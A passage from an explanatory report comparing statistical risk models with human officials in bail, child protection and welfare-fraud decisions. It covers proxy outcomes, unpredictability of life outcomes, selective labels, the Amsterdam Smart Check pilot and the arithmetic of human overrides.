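A model trained on a proxy outcome, such as rearrest, can predict the proxy accurately and still be badly wrong about the event the government cares about, such as reoffending. Suppose two groups of people reoffend at the same rate, 20%, but police catch half of the reoffenders in one group and a quarter of those in the other. The rearrest rates are then 10% and 5%, so a model that predicts rearrest accurately will rate the first group as twice as dangerous. Testing the model against more arrest records won't reveal the mistake, because those records contain the same error.

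Wang and colleagues list the proxy outcomes that several systems predict. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a county in Pennsylvania uses to help decide which families to investigate, is meant to identify maltreatment, but it predicts whether a child will enter foster care or be the subject of several reports within two years. Officials decide which children enter foster care, so the model partly predicts their decisions. ImpactPro, a commercial tool for finding patients who need extra care, predicts how much each patient's care will cost. Patients with poor access to doctors can be very ill and still cost little.

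*Against Predictive Optimization* lists proxies as one of seven shortcomings of "predictive optimization", its term for using machine learning to predict a person's future and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. The examples below come from the paper, and the last column covers whether the same problem affects officials.

| Shortcoming | Example | Does it affect officials too? |
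|---|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | A student who seems likely to drop out may just be moving away | Yes, but an official can ask the student why |
| The model predicts a proxy | Arrests stand in for crimes | Partly: officials can consider unrecorded harm, but they seldom find out whether they were right |
| The training data differ from the cases the model meets | In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data | Yes: officials also learn from other times and places |
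| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Crime is sometimes a spur-of-the-moment act | Yes |
| Performance differs between groups | COMPAS, a risk tool for courts, had unequal false alarm rates | Yes, if the groups have different base rates |
| People can't properly contest the result | Defendants can't correct wrong information that COMPAS uses | Less: an official can listen and reconsider |
| People game the measure | Job applicants fill their CVs with keywords from the advert | Yes: people also try to impress interviewers |

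The third shortcoming matters a great deal when decisions depend on a threshold. If a score that meant a 10% risk in the training data means 1% locally, a court that detains people above 5% will jail many whose real risk is far below that threshold. Recalculating the rates with local data fixes this, but it takes time and enough local cases.

The fifth is a mathematical result, and better data can't remove it. Suppose a score sorts people in two groups into a high band, where 40% reoffend, and a low band, where 10% do, and these rates are the same for both groups. If the first group has 50 people in each band, 25 reoffend and 75 don't. Of those 75, 30 were in the high band, a false alarm rate of 40%. If the second group has 20 people in the high band and 80 in the low band, 16 reoffend and 84 don't. Of those 84, 12 were in the high band, a false alarm rate of about 14%. The score is calibrated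 for both groups, yet people who don't reoffend are almost three times as likely to be labelled high risk in the first group as in the second. A judge whose estimates were calibrated would produce the same gap.

To see how common these problems are, Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples of predictive optimization and examined eight important ones. They found at least partial evidence of all seven shortcomings in all eight systems. The evidence is concrete for six of the seven in COMPAS, but only partial for all seven in Velogica, a life insurance tool. Partial evidence can come from a similar system or from the researchers' own analysis. Wang and colleagues conclude that people should presume such systems illegitimate until the developers show otherwise, and they offer 27 questions for developers to answer. In the abstract of the 2024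 journal version, they say instead that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms".

Those terms are the developers' own claims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. A tool can fall short of those claims and still do better than the officials it would replace, and the paper doesn't compare the two in its eight cases. It also doesn't recommend going back to officials' unaided judgement, which it describes as noisy, costly and biased. It proposes simpler models with oversight, reforms that make the resource less scarce, fixed categories of eligible people, and partial lotteries, which choose at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. It adds that lotteries may not suit decisions such as bail.

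Proxies can also be easier to challenge when a model uses them. Wang and colleagues accept that formal models make discrimination more visible, as in the public investigation of COMPAS. An official also has her own idea of what a risky family looks like, but other people can't inspect it as they can a model. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, propose that agencies ask, as social scientists have long done, whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture. They provide questions for an agency to discuss when it considers whether a prediction task is legitimate and whether the data suit it. If no recorded event comes close to the harm in question, the agency has a good reason not to build the model.

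### Lives that are hard to predict

A model may predict badly even with a suitable outcome and excellent data. The best-known demonstration is the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition that sociologists at Princeton University ran in 2017. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the competition.

The competition used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around the year 2000. From each child's birth to the age of nine, researchers had interviewed parents, teachers and the children, visited homes and tested the children, producing 12,942 variables on 4,242 families. Entrants had to predict six outcomes for each family when the child was 15: the child's school grades and grit (perseverance), whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it faced, whether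 the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. They built their models using the outcomes for half of the families. The organisers kept the rest for scoring, so nobody could do well just by fitting the known outcomes closely.

The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams and scored them by R², which compares a model's squared error with the error from predicting the average for everybody:

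R² = 1 − (model's squared error / squared error from predicting the average)

A model scores 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than predicting the average. *The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) reports best scores of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes.

The winners were only slightly better than a simple benchmark, and many of the 160 entries were worse. The benchmark used four facts: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and education when the child was born, and a measure of the outcome, or something close to it, from when the child was nine. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and combining them didn't help much. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a 2025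 paper on measuring accuracy, rescored the three yes-or-no outcomes with a different measure, partly because R² is hard to compare between common and rare events. The gains over the benchmark were small on that measure too.

The competition is now nine years old, and its methods predate today's AI systems. Whether newer methods would do better depends on why the predictions were so poor. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split the error into two parts. Learning error is the gap between a model's prediction and the true average for people who look identical in the data. Better methods and more cases can shrink it. Irreducible error is how much the outcomes of those identical-looking people differ, and no method can reduce it without a change to the task, such as collecting different facts or predicting a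 shorter time ahead.

To find out where irreducible error comes from, the researchers interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose child had done much better or worse than the winning model predicted. The model had predicted an average grade of 3.06 out of 4 for a girl they call Bella, but she got 1.50. Her father had died after the last childhood data were collected, and her mother had become depressed. Another girl, Lola, got 3.75 when the model had predicted 3.04. An elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning while her mother was in trouble, and her grandparents had rebuilt their basement to house Lola and her mother. The survey hadn't captured that support.

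A good caseworker might have found out about Lola's neighbour and grandparents, but nobody could have known when Bella was nine that her father was going to die. Irreducible error like that in Bella's case limits officials as much as models, so it is an argument against relying on long-range predictions from either. Facts like those about Lola give officials a chance to outperform models, though Grove and Meehl's review suggests that they seldom do. No caseworkers entered the Challenge, so it can't show how they would have done.

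A low R² can also make a model look less useful than it is. Bashir, the flood forecaster in the earlier example, had an AUC of 0.83 but an R² of only 1 − 0.0675/0.09 = 0.25. The same can happen with eviction, which affected about 6% of the families in the training data. Suppose 60 of 1,000 families will be evicted, and a calibrated model gives 100 families a 22% risk and the other 900 a risk of about 4%. Its R² is 0.05, about as low as that of the real models. But a council that could visit only 100 families would reach 22 of the 60 by using the model, and only about 6 by choosing at random.

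Of the 100 families the council visits, 78 would have kept their homes anyway. Offering those families advice does little harm, but if the model's output led a landlord to refuse them a tenancy, they would suffer for something that was never going to happen. Wang and colleagues similarly say that imposing a burden needs more justification than offering an opportunity. Salganik and colleagues recommend that policymakers check whether the accuracy they can achieve suits the purpose, and whether a complex model beats both a simple one and the experts by enough to justify its cost.

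Ranking people for help has another problem that accuracy doesn't solve. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) shows mathematically that when an agency serves the highest-ranked category first, a shortage of money can widen the gap between groups. Suppose 100 people need housing, 50 from each of two groups. The top category holds 18 people from the first group and 2 from the second, and the other 80 people are all in the next category. With 60 homes, the agency houses everyone in the top category and half of the rest, so 68% of the first group and 52% of the second get a home. With 20 homes, the figures are 36% and 4%. The first group's rate has gone from 1.3 times the second group's to 9 times, although the ranking and the people are the same.

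Moon and Guha compare this with giving each category a fixed share of the homes, so that every category gets some. Their argument applies equally to a caseworker's ranking, since it doesn't matter who put people into the categories. But it weakens the claim that better predictions let an agency achieve more with fewer resources, because part of the result depends on the number of homes and the rule for sharing them out.

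### When the question changes

Officials sometimes also have to recognise that they are asking the wrong question. Suppose a benefit agency uses a model trained to detect fraud, and one week it flags 400 unusual claims from the same town. The model will keep flagging such claims as possible fraud, but an official who knows that the town's factory has just closed will realise that the urgent question is how to pay people quickly.

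SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by a group of European science academies for the European Commission, argues for keeping AI out of some decisions. One reason is that, though machine learning is good at finding patterns in past data, climate change or war may bring situations with no such data to learn from. People can also redefine a problem when their first approach fails, which the review says "remains beyond AI's capabilities".

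The review gives three other situations in which officials should look for alternatives to AI:

- **Moral trade-offs.** Decisions in a pandemic or a drought set people's rights and interests against one another. The review argues that AI can't represent these values adequately or take part in democratic debate about them, and questions whether it has any mandate to decide.
- **Local context.** A system trained on one region or hazard may recommend something unsuitable in another, and changing conditions mean that it needs frequent recalibration.
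- **Trust.** Countries and agencies that have to cooperate in a crisis rely on personal relationships and diplomacy.

Only some of this bears on making risk estimates. Moral trade-offs concern F and M, and trust between agencies matters mainly once they have to act together. An agency can measure the problem of local context by testing the model on local cases. The review is also positive about AI for well-defined tasks with plenty of data, which it describes as typical of frequent disasters such as floods, wildfires and droughts.

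SAPEA's claim about redefining problems is the most relevant here and has the least evidence behind it. SAPEA supports it with a theory of how people make sense of events, citing work from 1995, not with tests of current AI systems. The reviewers had less than six months and describe the research on language models in crises as sparse. They also mention that newer weather models are getting better at handling unfamiliar conditions. An AI forecaster can already take a new question in plain words, unlike the fraud model in the example. So it would be unwise to assume that machines will never redefine a problem well.

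People are not always good at reframing questions either, and the British rule of setting aside poorly documented risks makes it easier to overlook something new. Even when officials reframe a question well, they can have a model estimate the probability. They need the authority to change the question and enough knowledge to see when it needs changing. SAPEA warns that they may lose that knowledge if they rely too heavily on language models, because people who stop analysing situations gradually get worse at it. It raises the same concern about moral judgement if officials routinely delegate hard choices. A government that automated its estimates would therefore need another way to keep its staff in practice.

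### Who can give a reason

Wang and colleagues imagine an American state, West Dakota, that replaces the minimum driving age with a model. Teenagers who pass the driving test get a licence only if the model predicts a low enough risk of an accident in the next year. Rejected applicants learn that the model used a wide range of data about their lives, including their behaviour at school. They can appeal, but they don't know what to say because nobody can tell them what counted against them.

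Most people would find this unfair even if the model reduced accidents. A 17-year-old who fails a driving test can find out what she did wrong and practise, but in West Dakota she has nothing to correct, and the person behind the desk can only repeat the result. Wang and colleagues argue that anyone subject to a decision like this should be able to see the data about them and details of the model, get an explanation they can understand, and have somebody review and correct mistakes. They judged that none of the eight systems they examined met this standard. Using an automated system, the Dutch government wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, and many of the decisions rested on incorrect data that the parents could not challenge.

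Simple published scores, such as the Public Safety Assessment, partly meet the demand for explanations, because a defendant can check every point. The credit-scoring company FICO chose simpler models partly because people could interpret them, after finding that complex ones were only slightly more accurate. The demand for explanations is therefore mainly an argument against complicated models.

A person given a list of points still can't tell from it why their total should mean losing their freedom. That depends on where officials set the threshold and how harmful they think a mistake would be, so only someone responsible for those choices can defend them. The same person needs the power to change the result, or an appeal is pointless. Hearing appeals takes staff and time, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive, so an agency that budgets for a model but not for appeals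 has underestimated its cost.

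## Comparing models with officials on individual cases

Most comparisons in Meehl's tradition came from medicine and psychology. Researchers have since used government records to compare models with judges, police and welfare caseworkers. The strongest evidence in favour of a model concerns missed court hearings in New York City. Even that evidence clearly establishes only that a model would improve some judges' decisions about the highest-risk and lowest-risk defendants. In Wisconsin, following a simple score would have produced more errors than the judge made, and Amsterdam abandoned a model that it had expected to outperform its caseworkers.

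### Two obstacles to a fair comparison

A judge never finds out whether the defendants she jailed would have come to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier human decision determines which cases have observable outcomes.

Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants, releases 60 and jails 40, and 12 of the 60 miss a hearing. If she had released everyone, between 12 and 52 would have missed a hearing, depending on how many of the other 40 showed up. A model trained on her records learns only from the 60 she released. If she jailed the other 40 for good reasons that weren't recorded, the model will underestimate the risk of people like them.

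Some researchers assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same record. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac made this assumption in a study of sentencing in Virginia. The study suggested that always following the state's risk tool would have shortened sentences and put fewer people in prison, with slightly more reoffending. But the assumption holds only if judges know nothing useful beyond the record, and whether they do is part of what a comparison is meant to test.

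Some courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, which partly solves the problem. Suppose a more lenient judge in the same court also sees 100 defendants and releases 90, of whom 27 miss a hearing. Random assignment should make the two judges' defendants alike on average, so releasing all of the strict judge's defendants would have led to roughly 27 to 37 missed hearings, a much narrower range than 12 to 52.

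Researchers can also use the lenient judge's cases to test a model. The model picks the 30 riskiest of the 90 people she released, and the researchers count those 30 as jailed. Adding the 10 she jailed makes 40, as many as the strict judge jailed. If 18 of the model's 30 missed a hearing, the 60 people still free account for only 9 missed hearings, against the strict judge's 12. Every outcome in this calculation is on record because the lenient judge released all 90 people. Nobody knows whether the 10 she jailed would have missed a hearing, so the method can't test a policy of releasing them.

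The other obstacle is that officials may have aims that the comparison ignores, which economists call omitted payoffs. Suppose a judge releases a single mother with a 40% chance of missing a hearing, because jail would leave her children without a carer. The judge then detains a man with a 20% chance because he has threatened a witness. If researchers count only missed hearings, the judge seems to have misjudged which defendant was riskier, though she may have known both risks exactly. Randomly assigning cases to judges doesn't solve this problem, because judges can pursue other aims whichever cases they get.

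Laboratory experiments avoid both obstacles by giving people and a model the same files and asking only for a prediction. In the best-known one, by Dressel and Farid, 400 people recruited online each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and predicted who would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time, according to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, and the commercial risk tool COMPAS was right 65% of the time. These experiments are weak evidence about courts, however, because the participants were not officials and saw a few relevant facts instead of the police reports and victim statements that a judge has to read. The participants also learned after each answer whether they had been right, which judges don't, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that people did considerably worse in experiments without this feedback.

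### Missed hearings in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues addressed both obstacles in a 2018 study of bail in New York City. They used data on arrests from November 2008 to November 2013, about 758,000 of which led to a decision on pretrial release. New York asked its judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court, so the outcome they considered should have been closer to the one the model predicted than in most places. Judges also worked in rotating shifts, so cases were assigned to them almost at random.

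The researchers trained a gradient boosted trees model on data about defendants whom judges had released. This type of model builds many small decision trees in sequence, each fitted to reduce the errors of the trees before it. The researchers then compared the model's predictions with the judges' decisions.

Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. The extra defendants jailed by stricter judges came from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just the top. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people charged with something minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

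A second model, which the researchers trained to imitate the judges' decisions rather than predict outcomes, also did better than the judges. Dawes had found the same with psychologists and admissions committees. The result suggests that some of the judges' errors came from inconsistency.

Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated what would have happened if the model had made the decisions. It could have cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. It could also have reduced racial disparities in jailing at the same time. "Crime" here mostly means missed hearings, so the 24.7% figure does not mean a quarter fewer robberies or assaults.

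These figures are simulations because no New York court released or jailed anyone based on the model's forecasts. The researchers had to assume how many of the defendants jailed by even the most lenient judges would have missed court if released. They tried several assumptions about how much the judges knew that wasn't in the files. They also checked whether judges had been making allowances for defendants' jobs or marriages, and the gains remained. But a simulation can't show how police, lawyers and defendants would have responded to a court run by a model, and it assumes that the court would always have followed the model.

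Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, reanalysed the New York records with weaker assumptions. He points out that pooling the judges, as Kleinberg and colleagues had done, assumes they all had the same aims and the same kind of private information. He instead tested each of the 25 busiest judges separately. Each had heard at least 5,000 cases, and together they had heard 243,118.

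His test looks for decisions that contradict each other. It compares defendants of the same race and age, sorted by the risk their records suggest. For example, 45% of the high-risk defendants a judge released might have missed a hearing, while no more than 25% of the low-risk defendants she jailed would have done so, judging by what happened when lenient judges released similar people. She could have had fewer missed hearings, without jailing more people, by jailing some of the first group and releasing some of the second. Such a pattern can't come from unusual harshness or leniency, from information that isn't in the file, or from discrimination by race and age.

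Five of the 25 judges (20%) failed the test. When Rambachan assumed instead that judges' aims might depend on the defendant's race and on whether the charge was a felony, eight (32%) failed. Both figures are minimums for the number of judges who made errors, because the test can miss some errors. The judges who failed underreacted to the record, treating the safest and the riskiest defendants as more alike than they were.

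Rambachan then simulated handing decisions to a model. He scored the results by a weighted average of two harms, the rate of missed hearings among released defendants and the share of defendants jailed. He assumed the worst about outcomes that nobody could observe. When the model made only the decisions at the extremes of risk where judges had made systematic errors, the results were never worse than the judges' and were up to 20% better. When it made every decision, the results depended on the weights, and for some weights they were up to 25% worse than the judges'.

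One explanation is that a defendant's record is most informative at the extremes. A defendant who has missed six hearings is a bad risk whatever he is like in person. In the middle of the range, the record is less informative, and what a judge learns in the courtroom may be more useful. If so, automation could improve a court's estimates for defendants at the extremes but worsen them for those in the middle.

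The result also depends on describing the judges' aims correctly. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, explain that unrecorded family circumstances could distort the test. Caring for a child alone, for example, might make a defendant more likely to miss a hearing and also make jail more harmful. A judge who released such people because of that harm would wrongly appear to have misjudged their risk. They add that New York changed its bail rules substantially in 2019, so the findings may not apply to the city's judges today.

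### A simple score in Wisconsin

The New York studies tested models that researchers had built for the purpose, whereas Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that courts use. In Dane County, Wisconsin, where they studied it, a judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying anything. A fixed local formula turns the PSA's three risk scores into a recommendation for one of the two. The data came from a randomised trial in which the judge saw the recommendation in only some cases, so the researchers could observe the judge's decisions both with and without it.

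In the 943 cases without a recommendation, the judge and the formula would have disagreed 284 times:

| | Formula: signature bond | Formula: cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Judge: cash bail | 89 | 149 |

The trial never let the formula decide a case, but the researchers could still compare it with the judge by looking only at the cases where the two disagreed. In 195 of these, the formula recommended cash bail but the judge chose a signature bond, so the court found out whether the defendant came back. If 39 of these defendants missed a hearing, the formula would have been right about 39 and the judge about 156. In the other 89, the judge set cash bail against the formula's recommendation, and nobody knows what would have happened without it. Even if the formula was right about all 89, it would have been right in 128 cases in total, compared with 156 for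 the judge.

The figure of 39 is invented to illustrate the reasoning. Using the real outcomes, and allowing for the unknown ones, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the formula alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge about missed hearings and new violent crime. In particular, it would more often have set cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble without it. A large language model they tested in the judge's place also did worse than the judge. That test dates from 2024 at the latest, so it is weak evidence about current models.

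The Dane County result seems to contradict the New York findings because the two comparisons measured different things. Kleinberg and colleagues had their model jail the same share of defendants as the judges did, so any advantage came from better choices about whom to jail. In the Dane County cases above, the formula recommended cash bail 36% of the time, while the judge set it 25% of the time. The error count gives equal weight to an unnecessary bail and a missed hearing. When most defendants would return to court without cash bail, a stricter rule will usually make more errors by this count, even if it ranks defendants by risk just as well.

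The Wisconsin result is therefore good evidence against replacing that judge with that formula. It is weaker evidence that the judge was better at estimating risk, because the county could have used the same scores with a more lenient threshold.

### How well the tools in use predict

Far more studies have tested risk tools on their own than against officials. Most report the AUC, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi collect the results of three large reviews:

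| Review | AUC |
|---|---|
| Six pretrial tools | 0.64 to 0.73 |
| Nine sentencing tools, all studies | 0.42 to 0.82 |
| Nine sentencing tools, studies of more than 500 people | 0.57 to 0.75 |
| Nine tools in 13 countries, any offence | 0.66 on average |
| The same tools, violent offences | 0.72 on average |
| The same tools, sexual offences | 0.74 on average |

An AUC of 0.42 means the tool ranked people less accurately than guessing would. The range is narrower in the larger studies, so chance probably explains some of the extreme results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have real predictive power, but that the evidence is too weak to show which is best or how any would perform somewhere new.

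Nearly all of these tools are older scoring formulas. The Level of Service Inventory, one of the most widely used in the world, dates from the 1990s. Researchers in clinical psychology and criminology chose its risk factors from theory and earlier studies. Researchers who tried to reconstruct COMPAS think it also more or less adds up weighted facts.

Courts have had little reason to replace these formulas. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* claims that machine learning predicts reoffending better than conventional tools, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider the evidence mixed. Rambachan's model, which combined two machine-learning methods and had hundreds of thousands of cases to draw on, had an AUC of 0.69 among the defendants the busiest judges released. That is within the range for the simple pretrial tools, though the populations differ. *Machine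 Learning and Criminal Justice*, a review of the field, warns that models nobody can explain could undermine the transparency and impartiality of court decisions.

All of these figures depend on the accuracy of the records behind them. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, found that datasets on pretrial risk can contain many errors and biased measurements. Rearrest is only a proxy for reoffending, whereas courts directly record whether a defendant turned up. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore trust studies of missed hearings more than studies of reoffending. The New York results are the best available partly because they measure missed hearings, but for the same reason they are a poor guide to whether a model would predict violence better than a judge.

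### A police protocol and the base rate

Police who answer a domestic-abuse call have to judge whether the abuse will happen again. In one study, researchers compared a conventional protocol, based on a risk questionnaire, with a rule that used only the base rate and so made the same prediction in every case. The protocol was less accurate. That alone wouldn't show it was less useful, because a rule that always predicts "no flood" can be accurate but useless. But the protocol was also no better at avoiding the more serious mistake of predicting no further abuse when abuse follows.

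Machine-learning models that used the same questionnaire answers as officials did better than the officials, if missing a dangerous case counts as worse than a false alarm. Models that used two years of criminal records did better still, and adding the questionnaire to the records barely helped. The facts the questionnaire collected seem to have been part of the problem, although Dawes trusted experts to choose which facts to collect.

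The researchers suggested using criminal records to decide which calls to answer first, and designing a more sensitive questionnaire to separate real dangers from false alarms among those calls. They didn't propose leaving everything to the model.

The comparison may underrate the protocol. If police protected the victims whom the protocol marked as high-risk, and this prevented further abuse, its correct warnings would be counted as errors. The comparison also tested a set procedure, so it can't show how well an experienced officer would do without one.

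### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tried to build a model to choose which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of investigations, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform its caseworkers. It gave its code and documents to journalists, who describe the project in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

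The model, called Smart Check, used 15 facts about each applicant, such as income, assets, housing and earlier benefits, none of which directly stated gender or ethnic background. The city chose a type of machine learning whose results people can explain. The model sent any application that scored above 0.56 for further investigation, but it replaced only the first screening. According to the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms, one employee would then check whether the case needed investigating, another would investigate it, and a third would decide on the benefit.

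The training data had two weaknesses. First, they came from past investigations, so the model learned about people whom caseworkers had already found suspicious. More than half of the applications in the data were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. Second, the label was an official's opinion, and the city admitted that its staff could interpret "investigation-worthy" differently, so the model was partly predicting those opinions.

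The city then tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Applicants without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be flagged wrongly than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were. The caseworkers had different biases, wrongly investigating women more often than men and non-Dutch applicants slightly less often than Dutch ones.

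Whether a model counts as biased depends on how people measure bias. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

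By three of these measures, the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse. By the share of flags that were wrong, it treated Dutch applicants worse.

The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data were labelled as worth investigating, compared with about 47% of the Dutch applicants. Because these base rates differed, the four measures could not all have been equal unless the model made no wrong flags.

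If p is the base rate in a group, t is the share of real cases the model finds and c is the share of its flags that are correct:

False alarm rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − c) / c] × t

Even if the model had found 60% of the real cases in both groups, and two thirds of its flags had been correct in both, its false alarm rate would have been 45% for non-Dutch applicants and about 27% for Dutch ones. Somebody therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters most.

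The choice of fairness measure also affects the evidence on courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a review of 11 studies found that pretrial tools predicted about equally well across racial and ethnic groups, although three studies found them less accurate for defendants of colour. The review measured fairness by how well the scores predicted outcomes in each group. Comparing false alarm rates might have led to a different conclusion.

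Amsterdam chose to equalise wrong flags as a share of all applicants, because an investigation burdens people who have done nothing wrong. Investigators can demand bank statements, call people to meetings and visit their homes. The city retrained the model, giving investigation-worthy cases more weight if the applicant had a Western nationality and less if not, and doing the reverse for cases that needed no investigation. This removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. But the model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap grew.

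The city then used the retrained model on real applications for about three months in mid-2023. The biases returned, mostly in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, which were about as likely to find a problem as before. The city announced in November 2023 that it was dropping the project.

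Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which is plausible for a model trained on data where more than half the cases were suspicious. A higher threshold would have meant fewer investigations, but it might not have corrected the reversed bias, which is harder to explain.

Before the pilot, the Municipality of Amsterdam had written that the model could identify the right applications better than a member of staff. The pilot produced no evidence of this, but it was also a poor test, because the model screened every incoming application and the city had no caseworkers' choices from the same months to compare it with. A better pilot would have assigned applications at random to the model or to a caseworker and had investigators check a sample from both groups, including unflagged applications.

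## Whether a human check improves the estimate

Agencies that adopt a model for decisions about people often keep an official to check it. In Amsterdam, an employee would have looked at every flagged application before anyone investigated it, and in American courts a judge sees the risk score before deciding. Agencies hope officials will catch the model's mistakes without losing its accuracy. This has mostly not happened in courts. In one American city, nine out of ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The most encouraging evidence is from a child protection agency in Colorado, where staff made better decisions when they could see a risk score, although they didn't simply follow it.

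### Why a person and a model might do better together

An official often knows things that aren't in a model's data, and the model gives the same estimate whenever the data are the same. If the official changed the model's estimate only when she knew something important, the two together should be more accurate than either alone.

Suppose a formula gives each of 100 defendants a 30% chance of missing the next hearing, and 30 of them will miss it. The formula's Brier score is 0.21. Emma, a judge, learns in court that 20 of the defendants have just lost their homes, which isn't in their files. Of those 20, 16 will miss the hearing. If she raises their estimates to 80% and leaves everyone else at 30%, her Brier score improves to 0.16. But suppose she also reacts to how the other 80 defendants dress and speak, which has nothing to do with their risk, and moves each of their estimates up or down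 by 25 points at random. Her expected score goes back to 0.21 because these random changes cancel out the benefit of her extra information.

Judges may also use less of their extra information than the theory assumes. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes a 2001 study in which Dhami and Ayton accurately reproduced British bail decisions with simple decision trees that used only a few facts. A judge who relies on a few facts in every case probably isn't looking for the unusual detail that would justify departing from a model.

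### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose a model makes yes-or-no predictions in 1,000 cases and gets 200 wrong. Officials override 300 of the predictions. If they choose these at random, about a fifth of the overrides (60) will correct errors. The other 240 will turn correct predictions into wrong ones. That leaves 200 − 60 + 240 = 380 errors, almost twice as many as the model made by itself.

If a model makes E errors, officials override n cases, and a share h of the overrides land on errors, then:

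Errors left = E + n × (1 − 2h)

Overrides therefore reduce the number of errors only if more than half of them land on errors. With 300 overrides, the results are:

| Share of overrides that land on errors | Errors fixed | New errors | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (random choice) | 60 | 240 | 380 |
| 50% | 150 | 150 | 200 |
| 60% | 180 | 120 | 140 |
| 67% (the highest possible) | 200 | 100 | 100 |

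The last row shows the best possible result because the model made only 200 errors, so officials who override 300 predictions will create at least 100 new ones. If they override only 20 and are right about 16, they make a small but safe gain, reducing the errors from 200 to 188.

An official who is less accurate than the model overall can still improve the results by overriding it only where she has good reason to. This could be true even if she would be right in only 70% of all cases and the model in 80%.

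The rule that overrides help if more than half of them are correct assumes that missing a dangerous case and raising a false alarm are equally harmful. Suppose a missed case is four times as harmful. Adding cases to the model's high-risk list then does more good than harm if over 20% of them turn out to be dangerous. Removing cases does more good than harm only if over 80% of them turn out not to be dangerous. An agency could then reasonably make it easier for officials to add cases than to remove them.

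### What judges do with risk scores

The randomised trial in Dane County also tested a human check directly. Using interim data on 1,891 cases, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the recommendation didn't significantly change the judge's overall error rate, or how often the judge set bail unnecessarily or released someone who then missed court or got into trouble. The estimates were fairly precise, so a large benefit is unlikely, at least for the one judge in the trial.

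The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases in which the judge saw it and in 69.9% of the cases in which the judge didn't. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only about 6 percentage points. The increase came from both stricter and more lenient decisions, so the share of defendants given cash bail stayed at about 25%.

Ben-Michael and colleagues then looked for when the recommendation would be useful. The best rule they found for reducing errors about new crimes was to show it only when the scores for missed hearings and new crimes were both fairly high and the tool also flagged a risk of violence. Even this rule would have lowered the error rate by only about one percentage point.

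*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) develops a way to measure how accurate judges are when they override an algorithm in bail cases, even though nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. The data come from one American city and start in October 2016, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and most chose no better than at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

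A court that wanted to let only the good judges override the forecast would need a long record of each judge's overrides to identify them. A judge who is right in 7 overrides out of 10 may be lucky, since someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 17% of the time. If she is right in 70 out of 100, luck is a very unlikely explanation. But the court would also have to estimate the outcomes it can't see, so it might take years to learn which judges to trust.

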